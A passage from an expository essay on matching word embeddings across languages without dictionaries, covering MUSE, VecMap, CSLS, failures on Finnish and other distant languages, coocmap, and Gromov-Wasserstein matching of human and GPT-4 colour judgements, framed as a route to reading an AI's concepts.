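3. Use these matches as the new pairs, and repeat until the fit stops improving.

This can work because correct pairs all favour the same rotation, while unrelated wrong pairs tend to favour different ones. But the loop can get stuck at a solution that is wrong for almost every word. When Artetxe and colleagues started it from random pairs, the accuracy for English and Italian was 0.02%. The sorted lists were therefore essential, even though they matched only about one word in 200 correctly.

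To avoid getting stuck, VecMap at first discards a random 90% of the similarity scores in each round, so that the pairs keep changing. It discards fewer when the fit stops improving. It also matches words both from English to Italian and from Italian to English.

MUSE uses a shorter version of the loop. It pairs frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours after adversarial training, treats the pairs as a dictionary and solves the Procrustes problem. This raised English-to-Spanish P@1 from 75.7% to 81.7%. Further rounds usually added less than one percentage point.

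Both programs have to deal with hubs, which are vectors that are close to a great many others. A hub may be the nearest Spanish neighbour of hundreds of English words, although it can be the right translation of only a few. MUSE corrects for this with a score called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here x is a rotated English vector, y is a Spanish one, and r is a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose an English word has a cosine of 0.60 with a hub and 0.55 with its correct translation. A plain nearest-neighbour search picks the hub. Now suppose r is 0.58 for the hub and 0.40 for the correct translation. We can leave out r(x), because it is the same for both. The hub then scores 1.20 − 0.58 = 0.62, and the correct translation scores higher, at 1.10 − 0.40 = 0.70.

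CSLS uses only cosines, so it adds no outside information. With a dictionary of 5,000 words, it raised English-to-Spanish P@1 from 77.4% to 81.4%. It matters even more in self-learning, where a hub that attracts many wrong matches in one round distorts the rotation in the next. Without CSLS, VecMap's accuracy for English and Italian fell from 48% to zero.

### How well the programs translated close languages

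Conneau and colleagues compared MUSE with a Procrustes solution based on a dictionary of 5,000 English words. Both used CSLS and embeddings learned from Wikipedia. The table gives P@1 in per cent.

| Languages | With a dictionary | MUSE, no known pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Spanish to English | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| English to French | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| French to English | 82.4 | 82.1 |
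| English to German | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| German to English | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| English to Italian | 63.7 | 66.2 |
| Italian to English | 56.3 | 58.7 |

The Italian figures come from a different test dictionary, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Within each row, though, the program without known pairs did about as well as the one with a dictionary, or slightly better.

VecMap did similarly well on a harder set of tests, which used text from web pages and news instead of Wikipedia. Its average P@1 was 37.3% from English to Spanish, 48.1% to Italian and 48.2% to German. The best earlier methods that used 5,000 known word pairs had reached 36.6%, 45.3% and 44.1%. VecMap found a good solution in all ten runs for each language pair. When Artetxe and colleagues ran MUSE on the same English and Spanish data with its default settings, it succeeded in six of ten runs and found nothing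 useful in the other four.

Matching without anchors was therefore possible, at least for related languages, but it is less clear that anchors had become unnecessary. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* that earlier comparisons had given self-learning and other refinements to the unsupervised programs but not to the programs that used known word pairs. When both had the same refinements, a program that started from 500 known pairs did better than the unsupervised one in all 210 language combinations they tried, and the unsupervised program failed completely on 87 of them. Known pairs gave better results even for languages as close as Spanish and Catalan.

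### Help from outside the structure

MUSE and VecMap mostly satisfy the strict reading of "relational structure alone". They use no known translation pairs and don't compare spellings. Numerals could not have helped MUSE, because its embeddings came from text without digits. But both benefited from conditions set up by the people running them.

Similar source texts made the largest difference. Wikipedia's editions in different languages cover many of the same subjects, so their words occur in similar combinations. When Conneau and colleagues replaced ordinary web text with Wikipedia, MUSE's P@1 from English to Italian rose from 45.1% to 66.2%. They also changed the training algorithm, but attributed only about two percentage points of the gain to that change. Vulić and colleagues later trained embeddings on parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents. The unsupervised program found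 a good match only between English and Spanish, and only when both languages' embeddings were trained on the same kind of text.

In each test, both sets of embeddings also came from the same training algorithm. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard tested how much this matters by matching English with English in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018). They trained five algorithms on two separate samples of the English Wikipedia. MUSE matched over 99% of the test words when the same algorithm had produced both sets of embeddings, but none when the algorithms differed, even if both had learned from the same sample.

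Yet a good solution existed in every case. A Procrustes solution based on 5,000 known words matched at least 96.7% of the test words across algorithms, so the structures were similar enough, but the search failed to find the match. Dev and colleagues also used known pairs, with one algorithm for English and another for Spanish. After learning from 5,000 pairs, their method ranked the right translation first for 31% of new words and in the top five for 69%.

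Conneau and colleagues had reported that MUSE could match English embeddings from different algorithms if the text was the same, which conflicts with Hartmann's result. The conflict may come from different settings or from chance, since MUSE's results vary a lot from run to run. If Hartmann's result is typical, a search for the concept of diamond in an AI's model could fail even if the human and AI structures were nearly the same, because people don't learn concepts by the algorithm that trained the AI.

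Both programs also used word frequency, which is a property of each word and not of its relations to other words. MUSE gave its discriminator only the 50,000 most frequent words in each language, while VecMap built its first dictionary from the top 4,000 and did its self-learning with the top 20,000. Frequency helps because common words in one language usually have common translations, so the two lists contain many of the same concepts. Raising VecMap's 20,000-word cut-off to 100,000 lowered P@1 for English and Italian only slightly, from 48.1% to 46.5%, but made the program about thirteen times slower.

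Finally, researchers had dictionaries to check the results against. Neither program used a dictionary to find its matches, but without one nobody could have known the matches were right. Dictionaries can also influence how researchers set up a program. Artetxe and colleagues found that an earlier adversarial method needed one setting for Spanish and Italian and a different one for Turkish, and choosing between settings is hard without testing some translations.

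Conneau and colleagues addressed this problem with a measure that needs no dictionary. MUSE translates the 10,000 most frequent words and averages the cosine similarity between each word and its supposed translation. In their tests, this average rose and fell with the true accuracy, so they used it to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. A similar measure could help with an AI's model, where there would be no list of correct matches, but an average over 10,000 words can't show whether any particular word is matched correctly.

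### What an average hides

MUSE scored a P@1 of 81.7% when translating from English to Spanish, so its first choice was wrong, or at least missing from the dictionary, for about 275 of 1,500 words. The score alone doesn't show which words these were.

Translation accuracy varies with the kind of word. For *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) had people label the parts of speech in MUSE's test dictionaries for German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi. About a quarter of the entries were proper nouns, such as names of people and places. They then tested RCSLS, a method introduced in *Loss in Translation: Learning Bilingual Word Mapping with a Retrieval Criterion*, which learns the map from known pairs and takes account of hubs during training. From German to English, it translated 83.0% of proper nouns correctly, 69.0% of common nouns and 57.9% of verbs. When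 the embeddings for the two languages came from less similar texts, accuracy fell to 37.6% for proper nouns but only to 64.0% for common nouns. This is mildly encouraging for a concept like diamond, whose name is a common noun, but even with the more similar texts, the method failed on about three common nouns in ten.

Rare words are harder to translate than common ones. In the experiment by Mikolov and colleagues, the correct translation was among the top five candidates for about 75% of words just outside the 5,000 most common, but for only about 60% of those ranked between 15,000 and 19,000. Standard tests contain few rare words. *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* (2019) found that MUSE's dictionaries for Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese are skewed towards frequent words and usually include only one form of each word.

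The test dictionaries are also incomplete, which makes the programs look worse than they are. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues examined 125 English words for which RCSLS's Bulgarian translation was scored as correct and that of a version of VecMap as wrong. For 73% of them, VecMap's answer was also acceptable, but the dictionary didn't list it. Often it was another form of the same word, such as "the joke" instead of "joke".

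Other mistakes were real, but many were close in meaning to the correct translation. For the Spanish "millas" (miles), the method of Mikolov and colleagues ranked "kilometers" first, "kilometres" second and "miles" third. For "imperio" (empire), it gave "dictatorship", "imperialism" and "tyranny". VecMap translated "depot" into the Bulgarian word for "train station".

The Procrustes method minimises the total misfit across all word pairs, which doesn't ensure that any single word is translated correctly. Suppose "diamante" and "zafiro" (sapphire) have a cosine of 0.8, and the rotation carries "diamond" and "sapphire" exactly onto them. Swapping the two translations adds 0.8 to the misfit. But if 5,000 pairs have an average cosine of 0.582, as in the best solution for English and Italian, their total misfit is about 4,180, so the swap raises it by only 0.02%.

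A single rotation may also suit some subjects better than others. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) learned separate linear maps for different neighbourhoods of words, including one around "multivitamins". The further apart two neighbourhoods were, the more their maps differed. A rotation that fits the vocabulary overall can therefore be slightly wrong for all the words about gems or minerals, which is enough to confuse close neighbours.

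Even a correct translation may not isolate a concept, because these programs give each written word a single vector, however many meanings it has. The vector for "diamond" mixes the gemstone with the playing-card suit and the baseball field, and the program matches it to whatever mixture of meanings "diamante" has in Spanish.

The cosine between a rotated word and its nearest candidate is a rough measure of confidence, so it gives some warning of mistakes. When Mikolov and colleagues translated only the English words whose best Spanish candidate had a cosine of at least 0.7, 17% of the test words remained. The first choice still differed from the dictionary's answer for 22% of these, though some of the differing choices were synonyms.

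## English and Finnish: where matching failed, and why

Without a dictionary, MUSE translated about four in five Spanish test words correctly, but from English to Finnish its first choice was right for fewer than one word in a thousand. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić reported the Finnish result in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018). They paired English with six languages that MUSE's makers had not tried, and Estonian with Finnish. Like MUSE's makers, they trained all the embeddings on Wikipedia with a single algorithm.

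They also gave the program outside help that was easy to obtain, replacing the word pairs that MUSE finds by adversarial training with a seed dictionary of identically spelled words. The table gives P@1 in per cent and a measure of how much the two languages' structures differ.

| Languages | No known pairs | Identical words as anchors | Structural difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 | 2.07 |
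| English to Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 | 2.56 |
| English to Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 | 3.14 |
| English to Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 | 3.27 |
| Estonian to Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 | 3.98 |
| English to Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 | 5.01 |
| English to Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 | 6.61 |
| English to Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 | 7.33 |

The anchors turned complete failure into partial success for Greek, Estonian and Finnish. They made little difference for Spanish, and they lowered accuracy when matching Estonian with Finnish, which are closely related.

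When MUSE was run on these three languages from different random starting points, about one run in ten did as well as it had on Turkish. If the runs are independent, someone who tried 22 starting points would have a 90% chance of at least one success. They would then have to recognise the successful run without a dictionary, perhaps by the average cosine between words and their supposed translations.

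### Measuring how alike two languages are

MUSE relies on the two languages' embeddings being near-isomorphic. Søgaard and colleagues tested this with nearest-neighbour graphs, which link each word to the words closest to it. They compared the graph for the ten most frequent English words with the graph for their German translations, and the links did not correspond. The links did not correspond for frequent nouns either. Out of ten random samples of English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one produced isomorphic graphs.

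This is a harsh test, because a single misplaced link is enough to fail it, and Spanish fails it while translating very well. They therefore introduced a measure of degree, which appears in the last column of the table:

1. Write each graph as a matrix called the Laplacian. The diagonal holds each word's number of links, every linked pair gets −1, and all other entries are 0.
2. Compute the matrix's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that depends on the graph's overall shape and stays the same if the words are reordered.
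3. Count how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach 90% of their total. Do this for both graphs and let *k* be the smaller count.
4. Add up the squared differences between the *k* largest eigenvalues of one graph and those of the other.

For example, four items linked in a star have the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0, and four items linked in a ring have 4, 2, 2 and 0. Three eigenvalues are needed in both cases, so the difference is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Two such rings have a difference of 0 however their items are labelled. Isomorphic graphs always have a difference of 0, but so do some pairs of graphs that aren't isomorphic.

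Across the eight language pairs in the table, this difference correlates with MUSE's accuracy at about −0.89. Eight pairs is a small sample, but the result is useful because the measure can be computed from each language's most frequent words, without a dictionary.

*Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) uses two further measures. Relational similarity is the correlation between the cosines of word pairs in one language and the cosines of their translations. It is the most direct measure of shared structure, but it requires known translations. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance measures the worst case. It is the largest distance from any word to its nearest neighbour in the other language after the best possible rotation, whether or not that neighbour is the right translation.

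Such measures could give engineers a rough warning that an AI's model is too different from human concepts to match. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) trained 25 sets of embeddings each for Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil, and matched them with English. In Ukrainian and Tamil, the sets with higher relational similarity to English tended to translate less accurately (the correlation was −0.54 in both languages). The measures may distinguish an easy match like Spanish from a hard one like Finnish, but they can't reliably show which of two similar attempts is better.

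### What 500 known pairs changed

Matching often fails between other languages too. Vulić and colleagues tested VecMap without known word pairs on 15 languages, none of them English, in both directions, and it failed on 87 of 210 combinations. They ran each combination five times and counted a failure only if all five runs scored close to zero.

The failures were concentrated in a few languages. VecMap failed on all 14 language pairs when it translated from Korean or Thai, and on 10 of 14 from Basque, but on only 2 of 14 from Catalan or Hebrew. When it was given 500 or 1,000 known word translations, it failed on none of the 210 language pairs.

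The score for each language pair is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a word 1 point if the right translation comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, then averages the points. Using 500 known word pairs raised the score from 0.000 to 0.192 for Finnish to Korean and from 0.000 to 0.189 for Basque to Turkish.

These anchors mainly served as a starting point for self-learning. When Vulić and colleagues fitted a rotation to 1,000 known pairs without self-learning, the average score was 0.071. VecMap averaged 0.140 without any known pairs, even with its 87 failures. The large gains came from combining a small dictionary with the structure of thousands of other words.

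A seed dictionary can therefore also help diagnose why matching failed. If a few hundred pairs let a program translate many other words correctly, the two structures were similar enough, but the program's search had failed to find the match. If thousands of pairs don't help, either the languages differ too much in structure or the embeddings were poorly trained. Researchers have blamed all three causes.

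### Differences between languages

A Finnish noun has many more forms than an English one. English has "diamond" and "diamonds". Finnish has "timantti", "timantin" (of a diamond), "timantissa" (in a diamond) and many others, each with its own vector and typical neighbours. No one-to-one matching can pair them all with "diamond". Smaller mismatches occur between closely related languages too. German uses "der", "die" and "das" where English uses "the".

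Søgaard and colleagues suspected that grammar explained MUSE's failures. They noted that English, Hungarian, Polish and Turkish usually mark grammatical relations on the dependent words in a phrase, as in "the *woman's* house", while Estonian, Finnish and Greek often mark them on the main word as well or instead.

French is an exception to the pattern, since it is also mixed in this respect but MUSE translates it about as well as Spanish. The number of grammatical cases doesn't explain the failures either, because MUSE works for Hungarian, which has more than ten, and fails for Greek, which has three. Estonian and Finnish both have complicated grammar, but MUSE can match them with each other. This suggests that success depends on how much two languages differ, not on how complicated either of them is.

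Differences between languages explain low accuracy better than complete failure. Even with anchors, accuracy in the table is 28% for Finnish and 83% for Spanish. Nouns, which include words for material kinds, may be especially affected. Without anchors, MUSE translated 81% of English nouns correctly into Spanish but only 27% into Hungarian. For adjectives, the figures were 86% and 53%.

### Undertrained embeddings

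Two years later, the same three researchers, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, attributed much of the failure to training instead. Languages that differ greatly from English often also have small Wikipedias, so earlier comparisons had confused the two causes. They found a correlation of 0.72 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the accuracy of translation from English by a method that starts from known pairs.

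One test removed differences in grammar by matching English with itself. One set of embeddings came from the full English Wikipedia and the other from a smaller sample of it. Even with known pairs, the match for frequent words became perfect only once the sample reached a million sentences. Less frequent words needed five million, which is more text than most languages' Wikipedias contain.

They also cut the Spanish Wikipedia to the size of a sample from the Quechua Wikipedia, roughly 400,000 words. Spanish's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.572 to 0.037, slightly below Quechua's 0.054. Too little text can therefore ruin a match between languages that otherwise match well. But both scores are so low that the comparison can't show how well Quechua would do with more text.

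Basque is more informative, because its Wikipedia is large enough for a reasonable match. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard removed one advantage of Spanish at a time:

| Text used | English to Spanish | English to Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Equal size and the same topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| The same, with words reduced to their basic forms | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

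The gap shrank by more than half, but only 0.048 of the reduction came from equal size and matching topics. The other 0.114 came from removing word endings, which are part of the grammar. Spanish also got much worse, while Basque didn't improve. For this pair, the table is at least as good evidence for differences between languages as for undertraining.

Lack of text doesn't explain MUSE's failure on Finnish either. The Finnish Wikipedia used in the first test had only 12 million words, so Søgaard and colleagues repeated the test with 1.7 billion words of Finnish web text. That was about as much text as they had for English, but P@1 was still 0.0.

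The quality of the text may matter more than the amount. *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning* (Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2019) compared embeddings trained on Wikipedia with embeddings trained on Twitter posts. Given 8,000 known pairs, VecMap translated 22.8% of test words from English to Farsi with the Wikipedia embeddings but only 0.4% with the Twitter ones, although the Farsi Twitter collection was almost twice as large. The best method tested reached only 1.8% on Twitter. The Twitter embeddings also had fewer dimensions, which may explain part of the difference. Matching failed on Twitter even with known pairs, so a better search without them would probably not have helped.

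### Matches that the search missed

In most of the failures, though, a usable match existed, as the seed dictionaries and the occasional successful runs of MUSE show. Results from Doval and colleagues also suggest this. On Wikipedia text, MUSE failed from English to Finnish while VecMap reached a P@1 of 19.6%. On web text, VecMap failed and MUSE reached 17.7%. Both kinds of text therefore contained enough shared structure for at least one of the programs to work.

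Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, traced VecMap's failures to its first dictionary. They replaced some translations in starting dictionaries with random words, then ran self-learning on the damaged dictionaries. It succeeded only when the starting dictionary's quality, measured by how close its translations were to the right ones, was above a certain threshold. VecMap's own first dictionaries were above the threshold for Spanish, French, Italian and German, but below it for Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai.

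To address this, they started with less detailed embeddings, compressed from 300 dimensions to 50 by keeping the directions along which the vectors varied most. VecMap matched these, and its translations of the 4,000 most frequent words became the starting dictionary for matching at 100 dimensions, then 200, then 300. The compressed embeddings of two languages resembled each other more than the full ones did, probably because languages share broad distinctions more often than fine ones.

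They also removed the strongest direction from each compressed set. In Japanese, this direction accounted for 97% of the variation, so nearly all the vectors pointed the same way. The average cosine between two Japanese words was 0.991, and removing the direction lowered it to 0.033.

The results, as P@1 in per cent, were close to what known pairs could achieve:

| Languages | VecMap alone | VecMap with 74 to 150 known pairs | Starting from 50 dimensions, no known pairs |
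|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.07 | 37.07 | 37.33 |
| English to Japanese | 1.03 | 49.01 | 48.87 |
| English to Vietnamese | 0.73 | 47.13 | 47.60 |
| English to Thai | 0.00 | 24.20 | 21.60 |

Weak search therefore explains the zeros in the first column, but not why the other columns stay so far below the 82% that the same method scored on Spanish. That gap must come from the languages, the embeddings or the test dictionaries.

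Li, Luo and colleagues asked an expert to examine 200 of the Chinese answers scored as wrong. About a quarter were acceptable, and another 18.5% were close in meaning to the right answer. Another quarter were plain errors, including some antonyms. Most of the rest were names or words the program had left in English.

They did not test Finnish, but Søgaard and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in that language. When they trained embeddings with fewer dimensions, MUSE's accuracy rose from almost nothing to 15% for Finnish, 14% for Estonian and 24% for Greek. For Spanish, it fell from 82% to 50%. Fewer dimensions made the match easier to find but lost details that distinguish words.

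### Matching raw co-occurrences

Wang (2023), in *Accessing Higher Dimensions for Unsupervised Word Translation*, skipped embeddings and matched the tables of co-occurrences behind them, with a program called coocmap:

1. Take the 5,000 most common words in each language and count how often each occurs within five places of every other. This gives each language a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns.
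2. Replace each count with its square root, so that very frequent combinations don't dominate, and rescale the rows.
3. Make a first guess at the word pairs by sorting each row and matching rows that look alike, as VecMap does.
4. Rearrange the columns so that paired words are in the same position. If the current pairs match "water" with "vesi" and "stone" with "kivi", each English word's links to "water" and "stone" line up with each Finnish word's links to "vesi" and "kivi".
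5. Match the rows that now have the highest cosine, with a correction for hubs, and use these matches as the new pairs. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

Coocmap is close to the purest form of structural matching, since it uses neither a rotation nor an embedding algorithm. It also needs little text. From English to Chinese, it passed 50% accuracy with 50 megabytes of Wikipedia in each language. It did the same from English to Hungarian with 20 megabytes of European Parliament proceedings, and from English to Finnish with 80. The Finnish text contained about 10 million words, slightly fewer than the Finnish Wikipedia on which MUSE had failed. VecMap, using embeddings with the standard 300 dimensions, failed on the same Finnish and Hungarian texts.

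These successes were somewhat easier than they sound because the parliamentary texts are translations of the same speeches. Wang shuffled the sentences so the program couldn't pair them, but the texts in the two languages still described the same events in almost the same proportions. Texts written independently would not be this similar.

The scoring was also generous, because it covered only common words and left out those whose translations were not among the other language's 5,000 words. In one test from English news to the Chinese Wikipedia, a score of 66% meant 1,411 correct translations out of 5,000 English words.

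Still, the full tables contain information that matters for telling similar concepts apart. Wang compared them with versions compressed to 300 dimensions. Compression gave more weight to links between similar words, such as "truth" and "true", and weakened links between words that are related but not similar, such as "molecular" and "weight" or "Portland" and "Oregon". Such specific associations could help distinguish diamond from cubic zirconia.

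### Distant languages in recent work

Distant languages are still difficult to match. *A survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* concluded in 2024 that unsupervised methods still did worse than supervised ones, and that even a small seed dictionary could help significantly. *Cross-Domain Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Pretrained Language Models* (2025) still included MUSE and VecMap among the standard baselines in its tests of English and Chinese vocabulary from medicine, law and finance.

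Translating whole sentences without translated examples depends on the same similarities. *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026) reports that translation quality varied widely across 28 language pairs and that the relationship between the languages was a crucial factor. Programs that learned parts of speech from these translations did well for Portuguese, with Spanish and French as sources, and worse for Basque and Turkish.

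Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2024), in *Self-Augmented In-Context Learning for Unsupervised Word Translation*, used large language models to outperform the matching programs across a wide range of language pairs. They asked a model to translate words without examples, then fed its most confident answers back to it as examples. But the model had already learned both languages, so it didn't have to match two separate systems. An engineer who wants to read an unfamiliar AI's concepts doesn't have a model that already learned both those concepts and human ones.

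*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) describes a newer method, Hyperspherical Gaussian Alignment, which again uses separate embeddings. The method starts from a random rotation and adjusts it to bring the two sets of vectors closer together. Each pair of vectors, one from each set, adds exp(−θ²/2σ²) to the score, where θ is the angle between them and σ sets how quickly this value falls as the angle grows. A pair pointing in the same direction adds 1, and a pair far apart adds almost nothing.

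The method needed no anchors for some simple image-recognition networks. Its only test on words used a few anchors, even though the languages were English and French, which are much easier to match than English and Finnish. Narayanaswamy and colleagues say that word embeddings often still need anchors. The test doesn't show whether the method could match English with Finnish.

### When the texts are about different things

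Matching can fail even between close languages when their texts differ in subject matter. Søgaard and colleagues designed a test of this with parliamentary, Wikipedia and medical text, which Vulić and colleagues later ran on VecMap. MUSE showed the same pattern as VecMap, with its accuracy from English to Spanish falling almost to zero when the kinds of text differed. Every collection had 1.1 million sentences, so the amount of text was not the cause. With identically spelled words as anchors, MUSE still achieved decent results in many of these cases.

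Coocmap could handle some mismatches after Wang made two changes. One capped the strongest and weakest associations in each table, because how strongly two words are associated depends heavily on the subject matter, while whether they are associated varies less. The other removed the 20 strongest overall patterns from each table. Coocmap then passed 50% accuracy in four mismatched cases, but it needed much more text. English and Spanish required 20 megabytes each when both came from Wikipedia, and 70 when the Spanish came from news. English Wikipedia and Hungarian news required 600.

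Even the improved program translated "fruit" as the Spanish word for oil and "800" as "600". In a Chinese test, it translated "cancer" as the word for disease.

Coocmap failed completely when Wang paired the English Wikipedia with Finnish or Hungarian parliamentary proceedings. The Finnish case is close to a controlled experiment. The same program had matched the same Finnish proceedings with English ones using 80 megabytes of each, but it failed with the English Wikipedia even when given 300 megabytes of Finnish and up to a gigabyte of English. The English text now covered different subjects and was no longer a translation of the Finnish, while Finnish grammar was the same, there was more text, and the search method had, if anything, improved.

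Such a mismatch makes the right correspondence much harder to find from structure alone, but some usable shared structure survives. When Vulić and colleagues started VecMap from 500 known word pairs or from identically spelled words, it found good solutions for English paired with each of Spanish, Finnish and Hungarian on every combination of texts.

Marchisio and colleagues measured how much a mismatch reduces accuracy when a program does have anchors. Their Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil embeddings came from news text, and they matched these with English embeddings from a slightly different training program. The table gives average P@1 in per cent, with and without a set of more than 6,000 known pairs.

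| English text | Bengali: with pairs | Bengali: without | Ukrainian: with pairs | Ukrainian: without | Tamil: with pairs | Tamil: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little news | 13.6 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| About 90 times as much news | 16.0 | 5.9 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| A large amount of general web text | 10.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 |

Adding more English news improved every result with known pairs and worsened every result without them. Marchisio and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that the larger English set may have become too different from the smaller sets for a program to match them without known pairs. For Ukrainian and Tamil, the extra news had already reduced accuracy without known pairs to zero, so only the Bengali figures show a further loss from switching to web text. The results with known pairs better isolate the effect of changing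 the subject matter, and they fell in all three languages.

They then recovered some of the lost matches by adding a second objective when training the Bengali, Ukrainian or Tamil embeddings. It pushed the 2,000 most frequent words towards the same overall spread of cosines as the 2,000 most frequent English words. This needs no dictionary, since it compares only sorted lists of cosines. With general web text on the English side, it raised accuracy without known pairs from zero to 13.5% for Bengali, 13.1% for Ukrainian and 6.8% for Tamil.

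The same approach could in principle help with an AI's model. Engineers could train embeddings of human text to resemble the AI's, without changing the AI. This would make a match easier to find, but because the human embeddings would be adjusted to fit, engineers would need an independent way to check that "diamond" still meant diamond.

### An AI trained on unfamiliar data

Matching human concepts to those of a language model trained on human writing resembles the easier cases here, because the model has learned from text about the things people talk about. For an AI that learned mainly from instrument readings or simulations, the task would be more like matching English Wikipedia to Finnish parliamentary text, and the difference in subject matter would probably be the most serious obstacle.

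Undertraining is less likely to be a problem for the AI, since capable systems learn from enormous amounts of data. It could be a problem for the human side, because people would have to judge the similarity of very many pairs of concepts. The results for Ukrainian and Tamil suggest that a large imbalance in data can itself prevent a match, even if the extra data improves one side's embeddings.

Weak search also causes matching to fail, but researchers have repeatedly reduced this problem. Starting with fewer dimensions worked for Japanese and Thai, and using raw co-occurrences worked for Finnish. A better program can find a match that an earlier one missed, as long as the right match still fits better than its rivals.

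Unfamiliar data can remove that advantage by changing which concepts are related. Human writing links diamond to rings, engagements and rubies. A system trained on simulations of crystals might link it to silicon and to boron nitride, another very hard material, and contain nothing about jewellery. The system might also divide the concept differently, with one item for a perfect lattice and several for lattices with particular impurities, much as Finnish divides "diamond" among many word forms. Even the best-fitting correspondence could then pair "diamond" with the wrong item.

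Known pairs would help, judging by how well 500 of them worked across different kinds of text. To get them, engineers would need evidence beyond structure, such as how the AI responds to known materials. They would also need to check the individual concept they cared about. In Doval and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia text, VecMap ranked the right Finnish word among its top ten candidates for 48% of English words, but ranked it first for only 20%.

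## Colours and everyday objects: matching human concepts to a model's

Asking people how similar things are measures human concepts more directly than word embeddings, which a program computes from text. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compared people's similarity judgements of 93 colours with those of two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Using only these judgements, its method correctly matched 85 of the 93 colours between people and GPT-4.

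### Collecting the judgements

The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. Each person saw pairs of colours and rated the difference from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, which include each colour paired with itself, so the researchers averaged the ratings within each group.

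The models received each colour as a hex code, six characters that web pages use to specify amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red is FF0000. In the prompt, the researchers explained that people had described pairs of colours by these codes, and asked for a rating on the same scale. They collected five ratings of every pair and averaged them.

Two more tables, computed from standard formulas, served as controls. The RGB table gives the straight-line distance between two colours' amounts of red, green and blue. The LAB table uses coordinates designed to reflect the differences people perceive. If GPT-4 had only done arithmetic on the hex codes, its ratings should have matched human ratings no better than these tables did.

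### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

The method compares two tables of distances without placing their items in a common space. It searches for a plan, Γ, in which Γ(i, k) is the amount of weight moved from colour i in the first table to item k in the second. Every colour has the same total weight. If each colour's weight all goes to a single item, the plan is an ordinary one-to-one match. A plan can also split a colour's weight among several items, which lets a program improve the plan in small steps.

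The misfit of a plan is the sum, over all i, j, k and l, of

(D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

where D and D′ are the two tables. Suppose people place red and pink 0.2 apart, while the model places items 12 and 40 at a distance of 0.7. A plan that sends red to 12 and pink to 40 adds (0.2 − 0.7)² = 0.25 to the misfit, multiplied by the two weights.

The search has five steps:

1. Rescale both tables so that distances run from 0 to 1.
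2. Start from a random plan.
3. Move weight around to lower the misfit. An extra term, whose strength is called ε, favours plans that spread their weight, which makes the calculation easier.
4. Repeat this 500 times with different starting plans and values of ε, and keep the plan with the lowest misfit, ignoring the extra term.
5. Match each colour with the item that receives most of its weight.

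The researchers used the colours' identities only afterwards, to count the correct matches. Random guessing would get about one colour right.

| Systems compared | Correlation | Colours matched, of 93 | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical vision and GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 | 91.4% |
| Typical vision and GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 | 11.8% |
| Typical vision and LAB | 0.71 | 4 | 4.3% |
| Typical vision and RGB | 0.60 | 5 | 5.4% |
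| Typical vision and colour-blind | 0.57 | 7 | 7.5% |
| Colour-blind and GPT-4 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.1% |

GPT-4 was therefore not just using either formula. GPT-3.5 got few colours exactly right, but it usually matched a colour with a similar one. When the researchers showed colour patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the matching rate was slightly lower than with hex codes.

The same method can match colours between groups of people. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, repeatedly drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision. On average, the method matched 51% of the colours exactly, and the right colour was among the top five candidates for 94%. The exact-match rate was 57% between colour-blind groups, but only 3.8% between a typical group and a colour-blind one.

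GPT-4's higher rate doesn't mean it resembles people more than they resemble each other. The comparison with GPT-4 used all 426 people's ratings, so its human table was less noisy than the tables for groups of 128. The later study also fitted embeddings to the ratings before computing distances, while the earlier one used the average ratings directly.

### How a high correlation can hide a failed match

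LAB's correlation with human judgements is only slightly lower than GPT-4's, but its matching rate is near chance. The two results can differ because correlation measures how well the tables agree under the correct pairing, while matching has to find that pairing and fails if any wrong one fits better.

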